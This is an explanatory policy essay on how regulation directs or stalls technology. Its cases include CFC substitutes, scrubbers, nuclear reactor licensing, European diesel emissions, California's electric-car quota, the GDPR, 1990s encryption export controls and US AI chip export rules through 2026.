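Dugoua found that 75% of the organisations with patents on CFC substitutes had never patented anything on the comparison chemicals. It is therefore unlikely that chemists simply moved from the comparison chemicals to CFC substitutes, which would have exaggerated the estimate. The finding does not show what research the chemists would have done instead.

### Scrubbers on power stations

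A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide from a power station's smoke, usually by spraying it with a mixture of water and crushed limestone that reacts with the gas. Engineers were washing the smoke of some London power stations as early as the 1930s. But a scrubber costs money to build and run and produces no electricity, so a power company had little reason to buy one until the law required it.

Margaret Taylor, Edward Rubin and David Hounshell studied what happened after the Clean Air Act of 1970 and a 1971 standard for new power stations. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of the work, these rules stimulated innovation that made scrubbers more effective and cheaper. Johnson reports that commercially viable scrubbers that removed around 90% of the sulphur appeared about 1980. Hounshell also co-wrote the car study, so the two studies are not entirely independent evidence.

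In 2003 the economist David Popp examined how the form of regulation influenced the way engineers improved scrubbers. Before 1990, regulations that in effect required scrubbers led to research on making compliance cheaper. A plant that had to remove 90% of its sulphur gained nothing by removing 95%. In 1990 Congress introduced tradable permits for sulphur dioxide, part of a shift towards market-based instruments that *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2019) traces. A company that cut its pollution further could now sell its spare permits. Popp found that inventions after 1990 increased the share of sulphur that scrubbers removed, which earlier ones had not.

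Scrubbers are weaker evidence that a rule can move a whole industry to a different technology, because the power stations kept burning coal. Spending on scrubbers may have displaced some investment in other ways of generating electricity, but a rise in scrubber patents cannot show whether it did.

### Fuel prices and clean cars

Research on car patents and fuel prices measures displacement more directly. In *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change* (2016), Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues followed individual companies' patents across 80 countries over several decades. They counted patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars as clean and those on internal combustion engines as dirty. Carmakers differ in where they sell, so a fuel tax in one country affects some more than others. These differences help separate the effect of fuel prices from worldwide trends.

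Companies took out more clean patents and fewer dirty ones when fuel prices, including tax, were higher. Dugoua reports an elasticity of clean patents to fuel prices of between 0.843 and 0.970, depending on the specification. This means a 10% rise in fuel prices went with about 8–10% more clean patents.

That is a strong response compared with other estimates. In a 2002 study of energy technologies, Popp found an elasticity to energy prices of only 0.060 in the short run and 0.354 in the long run. Dugoua's smaller estimate for CFC substitutes implies an elasticity between 0.14 and 0.27, if the treaty raised the price of CFCs by as much as an early forecast predicted. The technologies and methods differ too much to rank policies by these numbers. But given these estimates, a small tax probably won't transform a field quickly.

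The study shows companies shifting research between two known options, since electric cars were an old idea and hybrids were already on sale for part of the period. It does not show that expensive fuel led to the invention of clean cars. Dirty patents fell, so clean research partly replaced work on petrol engines rather than simply adding to it, as the theory of directed technical change predicts when research effort is limited.

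Aghion and colleagues also found path dependence. Companies tended to keep developing the kind of technology they had worked on before, whether clean technology or engines. They also responded to what other inventors around them were doing. Without higher fuel prices, much of the industry would probably have kept improving its existing engines, so the researchers simulated how large a carbon tax would let clean technology overtake dirty.

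Higher fuel prices differ somewhat from regulation, since oil markets move them as well as governments, and a company may pay more attention to a tax that it expects to last. The change in patents also overstates how much pollution the shift from dirty to clean research prevented in its early years. Some of the abandoned engine research classed as dirty would have made petrol cars use less fuel, at a time when nearly every car on the road burned petrol or diesel.

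## When does directing a technology stall it or send it the wrong way?

Rules and taxes can move research from one technology to another, but the new direction may be worse, and sometimes the whole field slows down. Critics of regulation often point to American nuclear power, European diesel cars, California's quota for electric cars and the European Union's data protection law. People remember these cases because something went wrong, so the cases can show how directing a technology fails but not how often.

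### From submarines to power stations

A nuclear reactor splits uranium atoms to make heat. Most designs need a coolant to carry the heat away and a moderator to slow the neutrons released when atoms split, so that they split more atoms. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. In the 1950s engineers also worked on reactors that used heavy water, in which the hydrogen is a heavier form called deuterium, and on graphite reactors cooled by gas or liquid metal. Light-water reactors came to dominate the world market.

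Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, traces this outcome largely to the US Navy, which wanted submarines that could stay under water without needing air for their engines. Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, chose light water before engineers had finished studying the other designs. When the government was about to cancel his aircraft carrier reactor, Rickover offered to build a civilian power station instead, which would still teach the Navy something useful. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted more research first but lost the argument. The station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957.

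By the end of 1960 the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building 33 more, and Westinghouse and General Electric had finished or begun eight power reactors in America and Europe. The two companies then offered utilities turnkey contracts, which fixed the price in advance and left the manufacturer to pay for any overrun. For the Oyster Creek station, announced in 1963, General Electric promised electricity at 60% less than the cost the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted a year earlier. American subsidies went only to types of reactor already tested in the United States, which helped the same two companies sell in Europe.

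Nobody knew in those years which design would make the cheapest electricity. A 1954 review that Cowan cites put two kinds of light-water reactor at 0.64 and 0.68 cents per kilowatt-hour, a fast breeder at 0.65 and a sodium-cooled graphite reactor at 1.03. According to the review, even the gap between the lowest and highest figures might fall within the margin of uncertainty. Experience then gave light water a real cost advantage. By one later estimate, the first completed plant cut the cost of future plants by 12% and the second by a further 4%. A rival design that had never been built would have had to start out about 15% cheaper to match one with two completed plants.

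It is harder to say whether light water was the wrong choice. According to Cowan, specialists considered it inferior, and heavy-water reactors had the better operating record. But that comparison doesn't adjust for differences in national regulation, and light water looks much better if each country counts once. Britain's government had trouble with the gas-cooled graphite reactors it chose instead. Dungeness B, ordered in 1965, produced no electricity until 1983. Bryan and Teodoridis blame regulators for favouring one family of reactors too early, but in Cowan's account that early support came mostly from naval orders and federal subsidies. Officials let a decision about submarines settle the design of power stations before anyone had properly compared the options for generating electricity.

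### Why American reactors became so expensive

Nuclear power is also the standard example of a technology that safety rules stopped. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* describes a regulatory ratchet, in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept tightening its rules and never loosened them, until new American plants were no longer profitable. Korzekwa estimates that safety oversight raised construction costs tenfold. The dates seem to fit this account. The NRC began work in 1975. Companies completed 133 of the reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorised since then have entered commercial operation.

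The dates also fit a collapse in demand. Until 1973 American electricity use grew by about 7% a year and doubled every decade, which is roughly how long a reactor took to plan and build. After the oil crisis growth fell to 2 or 3% a year, and at 2.5% electricity use takes 28 years to double. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and they cancelled many of them before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. High interest rates made the long building times more costly.

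Utilities had also ordered much larger reactors than anyone had experience running. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor with a full year of operation produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926. As a result, problems appeared in dozens of unfinished plants at once, whereas a slower increase in size might have revealed them one at a time.

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the causes in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*. They first looked at 107 American plants and found that the cost of a plant more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. They used overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built instantly, so interest does not explain the rise. Mixing different designs together does not explain it either, because costs rose within all four of the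 standard designs that Americans built in large numbers. In three of those designs, the first plant was the cheapest.

They then divided the cost of one design, a Westinghouse reactor, into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering offices, site supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase. Many of these costs had some connection with regulation. In 1988, government analysts listed the rapid growth of safety rules among the causes, along with design changes during construction, rigid quality checks, managers preoccupied with inspectors, and low morale.

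Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in if the reactor fails. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30% of the increase to inspectors and other safety staff interfering with work on site, another 30% to research and redesign, and about 40% to workers getting less done for reasons other than complying with rules. In one survey, construction workers were idle or unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because tools and materials had not arrived, crews got in one another's way or managers had planned badly.

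If the building's cost had doubled, removing the 30% would have left it 70% more expensive than in 1976 instead of 100%. Regulation may have raised the cost by more than that, because safety goals influenced some of the redesign and constant inspection probably hurt morale. The building also accounts for only 3 or 4% of a plant's cost, and the comparison starts in 1976, after rules had been tightening for several years. The study therefore cannot rule out a large effect. But it does not support blaming regulation alone for a tenfold rise, and Korzekwa does not separate the effect of safety oversight from the effects of bad management, falling productivity or the rush to build bigger reactors.

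Regulation and poor economics together slowed invention in nuclear power. Korzekwa argues that because companies built fewer plants, they ran fewer small experiments with new designs and learned less about building cheaply and safely. AI Impacts points out that even the novel reactors now running in China are based on old ones. A Chinese molten-salt reactor that produces 2 megawatts of heat follows an American one that produced 7 megawatts in the 1960s, and a Chinese plant fuelled with small balls of uranium and graphite follows a German reactor that started in 1967. After light-water reactors had become dominant and then stalled, companies had little reason to pay to develop anything else.

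### The licensing reforms of 2024 to 2026

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with support from both parties in 2024. The act lowered the hourly fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews and made the agency rewrite its mission to include enabling the use of nuclear energy, according to the NRC's *About the ADVANCE Act*. President Trump went further in May 2025 with an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). The order gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor. It also tells the agency to reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, does proportional harm. The order calls this assumption unscientific, though a 2006 review by the US National Academies supported it.

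One reform addresses light water's legal advantage. The main licensing rules date from 1956, and regulators wrote them around light-water reactors, so a company with a different design had to apply for one exemption after another. In March 2026 the NRC (2026) issued an alternative set, Part 53, that developers can use for any type of reactor. The new rules move from a design standard towards a performance standard by setting safety criteria and leaving more of the design to the applicant. The change came fifty years after the agency's founding, and Congress had to order it.

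More changes followed that autumn. In September the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a broad revision of its rules for new and existing plants (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). Public hearings on disputed applications, which often lasted years, should now take about a year in most cases, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The NRC's independent committee of safety experts will concentrate on new designs and the most important safety questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

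Most of these reforms shorten the time before construction starts. They will help developers who could build cheaply if they had a licence, but they will not get materials to a building site on time. At the two most recent American projects, crews placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than industry guidelines assume. The part of the executive order most relevant to that problem, which has had less attention, directs the NRC to require strong justification before demanding design changes once construction has started. This should reduce the rework that the 1988 analysts complained about.

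Another new rule could repeat the history of light-water reactors, which reached the civilian market faster because of naval orders in the 1950s. Developers may now rely on earlier approvals by the energy or defence departments if those departments have tested the design. The NRC expects this to reduce duplicated work, and it probably will. But it also gives designs that suit the armed forces a faster route to the civilian market.

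### Diesel cars and the carbon target

In 1998 European carmakers promised the European Commission to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars by about a quarter, to 140 grams per kilometre, by 2008. In 2009 the EU replaced this promise with a binding limit of 130 grams for 2015. Selling more diesels was the easiest way to comply, because a diesel engine gets more work from each litre of fuel and typically emits 10 to 20% less carbon dioxide than a similar petrol engine.

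Taxes also favoured diesel. Most European governments already taxed diesel less than petrol, largely to please hauliers, and several began to tax cars by their carbon dioxide emissions. After Ireland did so in 2008, diesel's share of new cars there rose from under a third to more than two thirds in about four years. Across western Europe, it rose from about 14% in 1990 to about 56% in 2011. Part of the rise came from high-pressure fuel injection, which had made diesel cars quieter and quicker by the late 1990s.

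A diesel engine burns its fuel with more air than it needs, which leaves oxygen in the exhaust, and a three-way catalytic converter cannot remove nitrogen oxides when oxygen is present. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles. The EU set a looser limit on these gases for diesel cars than for petrol cars. It could have held diesel cars to the petrol limit and accepted slower sales, as the United States in effect did. The table compares the limits with the average on-road emissions that the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, estimated in 2014.

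| Nitrogen oxides, grams per km | Petrol limit | Diesel limit | Diesel cars on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 3 (from 2000) | 0.15 | 0.50 | about 1.0 |
| Euro 4 (from 2005) | 0.08 | 0.25 | about 0.8 |
| Euro 5 (from 2009) | 0.06 | 0.18 | about 0.8 |
| Euro 6 (from 2014) | 0.06 | 0.08 | about 0.6 |

Between 2000 and 2014 the limit on diesel emissions fell by 84%, but emissions on the road fell by only about 40%. The official test explains much of the gap. Cars ran on rollers in a laboratory for 20 minutes, accelerating gently and averaging 34 kilometres an hour. Engineers could tune the exhaust controls to work well in those conditions and do much less in others, which saved fuel and reduced wear on the equipment. Some of the Euro 6 cars that the ICCT tested came close to the limit on the road, so makers evidently had the technology to comply.

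Volkswagen went further and broke the law. In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University measured emissions from three diesel cars on American roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly complied. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised the official test, using signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which barely moves when a car is on rollers. The software ran the exhaust controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

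The weak test did more harm to Europe's air than the fraud did, because cars from nearly every maker exceeded the limits on the road. Jan Eiof Jonson and colleagues estimated in 2017 that nitrogen oxides from light diesel vehicles were causing about 10,000 early deaths a year in Europe, roughly half of them from emissions above the legal limits.

Europe had accepted dirtier air in exchange for lower carbon emissions, but the carbon savings were smaller than official tests indicated. By the ICCT's estimates, new cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the test in 2001, and 42% more in 2015. The official average fell over that period from about 170 grams per kilometre to about 120, a cut of 29%. Adjusted for the gap between test and road emissions, the average fell from about 185 grams to about 170, a cut of 8%.

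The EU was slow to correct the mistake. Its own scientists published on-road emissions measurements far above the limits in 2011, but regulators did not make carmakers test new models on the road until 2017. Later diesels are much cleaner. By 2017, though, the industry had spent two decades on the technology, and European companies that depended on diesel had reason to defend it. Buyers abandoned diesel faster than regulators did, and its share of new EU cars was down to about 12% in 2024.

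### California's electric-car quota

In January 1990 General Motors showed a prototype electric car called the Impact, and its chairman soon announced plans to sell one. That September the California Air Resources Board ordered the seven largest carmakers to ensure that a fixed share of the cars they sold in the state were zero-emission vehicles, which at the time meant battery cars. Like the exhaust limits of 1970, this was a technology-forcing standard. But catalytic converters had been used in mines for years before Congress set those limits, while no battery in production in 1990 could give a family car an acceptable range at an acceptable price.

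| Year of decision | What the Board required |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 2% of sales in 1998–2000, 5% in 2001–02 and 10% from 2003 |
| 1996 | No quota before 2003; the 10% remained |
| 1998 | Very clean petrol cars could supply up to 6 of the 10 percentage points |
| 2003 | Carmakers could comply for several years by building 250 fuel-cell cars between them by 2008 |
| 2008 | About 7,500 zero-emission cars in 2012–14, down from 25,000, plus many plug-in hybrids |
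| 2012 | About 15% of sales by 2025, including plug-in hybrids |
| 2022 | 35% of sales in 2026, rising to 100% in 2035 |

The Board first retreated after independent battery experts told it in 1995 that suitable batteries would not be in production before about 2000. In exchange for the delay, carmakers agreed to put up to 3,750 electric cars on the road as a trial. General Motors built a little over 1,100 EV1s, which at first went between 55 and 95 miles on a charge. It leased the cars, then took them back and crushed most of them. Carmakers also sued, and in 2002 a federal court temporarily blocked the rule.

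The 2003 version directed some of the effort toward a technology that has so far failed. It encouraged fuel-cell cars, which make electricity from hydrogen on board, because they seemed likely to avoid the short range of battery cars. Carmakers spent heavily on them, but Americans bought fewer than 20,000 over the next two decades.

California's 1990 quota did little to develop the batteries that made electric cars practical or to lower their price. Sony began selling lithium-ion cells for video cameras in 1991, and makers of phones and laptops then paid for years of improvement. The price of a car's battery pack fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023, mainly because factories in Asia produced so many.

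The quota did preserve knowledge and later provided money. Alan Cocconi, an engineer who had helped design the Impact, went on to build an electric sports car that convinced Tesla's founders such a car was possible. Under the revised rules, a company that sold more zero-emission cars than required could sell its surplus credits to one that sold too few. Tesla made its first quarterly profit, about $11 million, at the start of 2013. It received about $68 million for these credits that quarter and would have made a loss without them, which would have mattered to investors deciding whether to keep funding the company.

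The Board pushed carmakers in the right direction, but roughly twenty years too early. If it had kept to the original quotas, carmakers would have had to sell electric cars at a heavy loss or sell fewer cars in California. Instead it gave way so often that carmakers learned lawsuits and lobbying were cheaper than compliance, as happened with airbags. But it never abolished the rule, so a market for credits was ready when a company with a usable electric car appeared.

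### Data protection and the missing apps

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect across the EU in May 2018, covers almost any organisation that handles the personal data of people in Europe. These organisations need a legal basis, such as consent, to use the data. They must collect no more than they need, let people see and delete their data, and build privacy into their products. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

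*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, so losing them may have done little harm. Janssen and colleagues were more concerned about the apps that developers never launched. If developers can't predict which apps will succeed, higher costs will prevent some successes as well as failures. For example, if 1 app in 100 becomes popular, halving the number of launches from 1,000 to 500 cuts the number of popular apps from 10 to 5. To estimate the loss, the researchers built a model in which developers enter the market as long as they expect to cover their costs.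 They estimated that, in the long run, the GDPR reduced both the use of apps and their value to consumers by about a third.

The drop in launches is too large and too well timed to dismiss, but the size of the GDPR's effect is less certain. Apps in the store are available in many countries at once, so there was no clearly unaffected group to compare them with. Google also removes poor apps for reasons unrelated to the GDPR. The estimated loss to consumers includes no value for privacy, so someone who stops using an intrusive app counts as worse off even if the app had been selling their location.

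The law also seems to have helped large companies at first. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that in the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside companies for advertising, measurement and similar services for European visitors. Websites tended to drop the smaller companies, so the market became 17% more concentrated, and the shares of Google and Facebook grew. Most of the change faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

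Researchers have measured the gains in privacy technology less well. Nicholas Martin and colleagues, who studied start-ups as the law was coming in, found that it encouraged some innovation and prevented some. Some founders abandoned products, while others designed theirs to need less data or sold compliance tools. OneTrust, an American company founded in 2016 to sell privacy software, was worth more than $5 billion by 2021. Its valuation shows strong demand for help complying with the law, but software that manages consent forms does not necessarily improve privacy.

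The GDPR gave engineers a much less clear target than the exhaust limits did. A carmaker in 1975 could measure whether its car emitted less than 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons per mile. An app developer in 2018 could hire lawyers and still not know whether its practices would satisfy a regulator. Large companies can spread the cost of legal advice over millions of users, which a student writing a first app can't do. In May 2025, seven years after the law took effect, the European Commission proposed to exempt most firms with fewer than 750 employees from some of the law's record-keeping requirements.

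### What separated the failures from the successes

The table sets the troubled cases beside two rules that worked fairly well, the American exhaust limits and the Montreal Protocol on CFCs.

| Case | What officials measured | How they tested it | Whether they could revise it | How near a substitute was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaust limits of 1970 | Three pollutants per mile | Laboratory drive, with controls lasting 50,000 miles | Often delayed, but strict interim limits remained | Converters already worked in mines |
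| Montreal Protocol | CFCs made, used and traded | National reports, with independent air sampling | Tightened in 1990 and 1992 | Known chemicals without cheap production |
| Light-water reactors | Fitness for submarines | Service at sea | Hardly, once utilities had ordered plants | Rival designs at an early stage |
| European diesel | Carbon dioxide strictly, nitrogen oxides loosely | Short laboratory drive | Yes, but slowly | Petrol hybrids on sale from 2000 |
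| California's quota | Share of cars without exhaust | Sales records | Repeatedly weakened, later strengthened | No adequate battery for about 20 years |
| GDPR | Lawful handling of data | Complaints and investigations | Barely changed in seven years | Advertising without personal data, which often earns less |

Whether a technology went the wrong way depended mostly on what regulators measured. The 1970 law limited three pollutants together, so carmakers could not meet one limit by ignoring another, although Congress later relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides. European policy strongly discouraged one harm but only weakly discouraged another from the same engine. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by counting the harmful chemicals themselves. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) warns of a similar mistake with AI models.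 Regulators like to use features such as computing power because these are easy to define and measure, but they are often poor guides to the harm a model may do in a particular use.

A rule can work even if it relies on a laboratory test, as American regulators did in the 1970s. Carmakers tried to evade that test too, and Volkswagen paid a $120,000 penalty in 1974 over switches that turned off exhaust controls at certain temperatures. It is harder for a company to prepare for a test that anybody might carry out than for one it knows about. In the later diesel case, outsiders found the fraud with their own instruments. Similarly, in 2018 scientists sampling the air noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

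Being able to revise a rule was of limited help. California could change its quota whenever it liked, so carmakers had good reason to wait for the next change. Exhaust limits were also postponed, but most carmakers still needed converters to meet the limits that replaced them. Revision seems to work best when the new rule is still hard to meet. Even when a law is easy to amend, physical investment can make its effects hard to undo, since a reactor runs for forty years or more and a diesel car for about fifteen.

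How close a substitute was to being ready helps explain the stalls more than the wrong turns. California had no technology that could meet its first deadline, and no amount of pressure on carmakers would have produced a good battery by 1998. Europe, however, chose diesel even though hybrids were available. Regulators need outside advice to judge how close a substitute is. The EPA got it from catalyst makers in 1972, and California got it from its panel of battery experts in 1995. The advice was broadly right both times, but California's panel reported five years after the Board had set the quota.

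## Does a chosen direction survive competition between countries?

A government can set a good target and test it well but still lose control of a technology to people abroad. Companies may move to other countries, sell the old version to foreign customers, or lose business to rivals that never had to comply. But some national rules have spread far beyond the countries that made them, so competition does not always favor the country with the loosest rules.

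### How a rule spreads or leaks

*Trading Up* (1995), by the political scientist David Vogel, describes one way that strict rules spread between countries. German carmakers sold many cars in the United States, where California had the strictest exhaust limits, so by the 1980s they knew how to build cars with catalytic converters. West Germany then pressed for similar limits across the European Community, against the opposition of French, Italian and British makers of small cars, for whom converters were a bigger expense. Vogel called this the California effect. It requires a rich market with strict rules, producers who gain when their rivals must comply too, and trade ties close enough for that market's rules to influence other countries. Its opposite is the Delaware effect, named after the small state that attracts company registrations with rules that managers like.

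The legal scholar Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2020) gives a fuller account of how the EU sets rules for companies worldwide without a treaty. Bradford argues that this requires a large market, regulators able to enforce the rules, the political will to make them strict, a target that cannot move away, and production that is costly to divide between markets. Consumers are a good target because they stay where they live, whereas investors can move their money. Companies that have applied an EU rule everywhere may then ask their own governments to adopt it, so that domestic competitors bear the same cost.

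When the EU required phones to have a USB-C charging port, Apple changed the iPhone worldwide, because a separate European phone would have complicated production. But when another EU law made Apple allow rival app stores, it did so only in the EU, since software can check where a user lives. An AI developer can likewise easily change what a chatbot shows in one country, but training a second model for that country would be expensive. Rules on training should therefore spread to other countries more readily than rules on what users see, provided the developer doesn't leave the regulated market.

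| Mechanism | Effect on a rule | When it operates |
|---|---|---|
| A market too large to leave | Spreads it | Sales there are worth more than compliance costs, and regulators can catch violations |
| The cost of making two versions | Spreads it | Separate production costs more than following the strict rule everywhere |
| Trade penalties | Spread it | Members buy a lot from outsiders and can identify forbidden goods, as under the Montreal Protocol |
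| Relocation | Undercuts it | The rule applies where people work rather than where they sell, and they can move cheaply |
| Copying | Can do either | Governments copy a law they admire, or foreign developers copy a technology that is easy to reproduce |

Export controls work differently because the government withholds a product rather than access to customers. This gives the government influence only while foreigners cannot get or make an adequate substitute, and each refused sale gives someone a reason to make one.

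### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long number, can read it. A key of 40 binary digits, or bits, has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition. American companies could sell software with keys of any length at home, but they could get routine permission to export mass-market software only if it used keys of about 40 bits, which an intelligence agency could break by trying every value.

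Others could soon break 40-bit keys too. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke one used by Netscape's web browser in eight days with about 120 computers. Netscape offered Americans a 128-bit version, but getting it took some paperwork, so many of them used the 40-bit one.

The Clinton administration also tried to direct the technology when it announced the Clipper chip in 1993. The chip encrypted telephone calls with a strong 80-bit key. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves. Officials hoped that government purchases and easier export permission would make Clipper the standard. Foreign customers had no reason to buy a telephone that American officials could listen to, and few Americans wanted one. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that a user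 could forge the data that identified the chip to investigators, because the check on that data had only 65,536 possible values. A forger could then use the encryption without giving officials access.

Meanwhile, strong encryption spread abroad. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon circulated in other countries. Supporters later printed its source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers overseas scanned the pages. A 1999 survey led by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. That year the American company RSA opened an Australian subsidiary to sell products it could not easily export from the United States. In January 2000, facing lawsuits, industry lobbying and a hostile Congress, the US government let companies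 export retail products with keys of any length after a single review.

Software makers had built weak, export-grade encryption into the protocols that connect browsers to websites, and many never removed it after the export rule ended. In 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, in which an eavesdropper could alter the opening messages of a connection so that both sides used an export-grade key, then break that key with about $100 of rented computing. Roughly a third of the secure websites that browsers trusted were vulnerable, including the public site of the National Security Agency, which had wanted the export limits. Researchers found a similar flaw, Logjam, two months later.

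The controls probably delayed the use of strong encryption abroad by some years, and intelligence agencies may have valued that delay highly. But the controls didn't set a lasting direction, because the mathematics was public, copying the software cost nothing, and foreign programmers were skilled enough to write their own.

### Chips designed to fit under a limit

AI chips are harder to copy than software because one American company designs most of them and very few factories can make them. The United States began restricting their export to China in October 2022, partly to limit the models that Chinese companies could train. The policy mainly affects the pace of AI development in China, but it also affects the direction by influencing which hardware and methods Chinese companies develop.

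The limits are based on total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The 2022 rule applied to a chip only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which could calculate as fast as the chips they replaced but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second.

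A year later the government closed loopholes in the first rule, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* recounts. It dropped the link-speed test, so the H800 was now forbidden. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored only about 2,400 but moved data in and out of memory faster than the forbidden H100. The H20 was therefore poor for training models but good for running them, just as developers were building models that reason at length and need much more computing to run.

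| Rule | What it limited | What companies could sell |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Processing and link speed, if both were high | A800 and H800, with slower links |
| October 2023 | Processing, and processing per unit of chip area | H20, with slow processing and fast memory |
| January 2026 | Processing and memory speed, for chips already on sale in the US | H200 and AMD's MI325X, unmodified |

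Each early export rule, like the European diesel limits, left one valuable feature unmeasured, and engineers improved or preserved it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made this harder. The bureau, which licenses American exports, allows case-by-case review only for chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, and sellers must explain any change to a chip's specifications. Nvidia therefore cannot design a new chip to fit under the limit.

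### The rules in force in December 2026

Under the January rule, a company may apply to send China chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory that moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. It must certify that the sale will not delay American orders, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Approved chips pass through the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff on them. Officials normally refuse applications to sell more powerful chips, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

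A second rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is meant to bring controls on remote access to advanced chips into line with those on physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that since 2023, companies headquartered in China had needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world. But they could still rent computing power from data centres that others owned.

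Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides companies headquartered in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, with more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H200s. Data centres linked to work as one are counted together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work among connected buildings. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Exporters now also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. The rule formally removed most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan that the Trump administration had never enforced.

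Congress may go further. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). One measure would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Another would make companies track their processors to prevent smuggling (The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026).

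### Two governments limiting the same chips

The January rule had an aim that was hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States should sell China enough chips that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack". He was counting on path dependence, since programmers who write for Nvidia's software make the next Nvidia chip easier to sell. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued similarly in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia gains from this policy, but the argument does not depend on its motives, because every sale it loses in China can go to Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, and help fund better competing chips.

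China's government seems to have understood the bet and declined it. By November the Commerce Department had licensed 879,868 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips that companies had sought to send to Chinese firms, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Far fewer arrived. In July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). Beijing let in the first H200s in August, but James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

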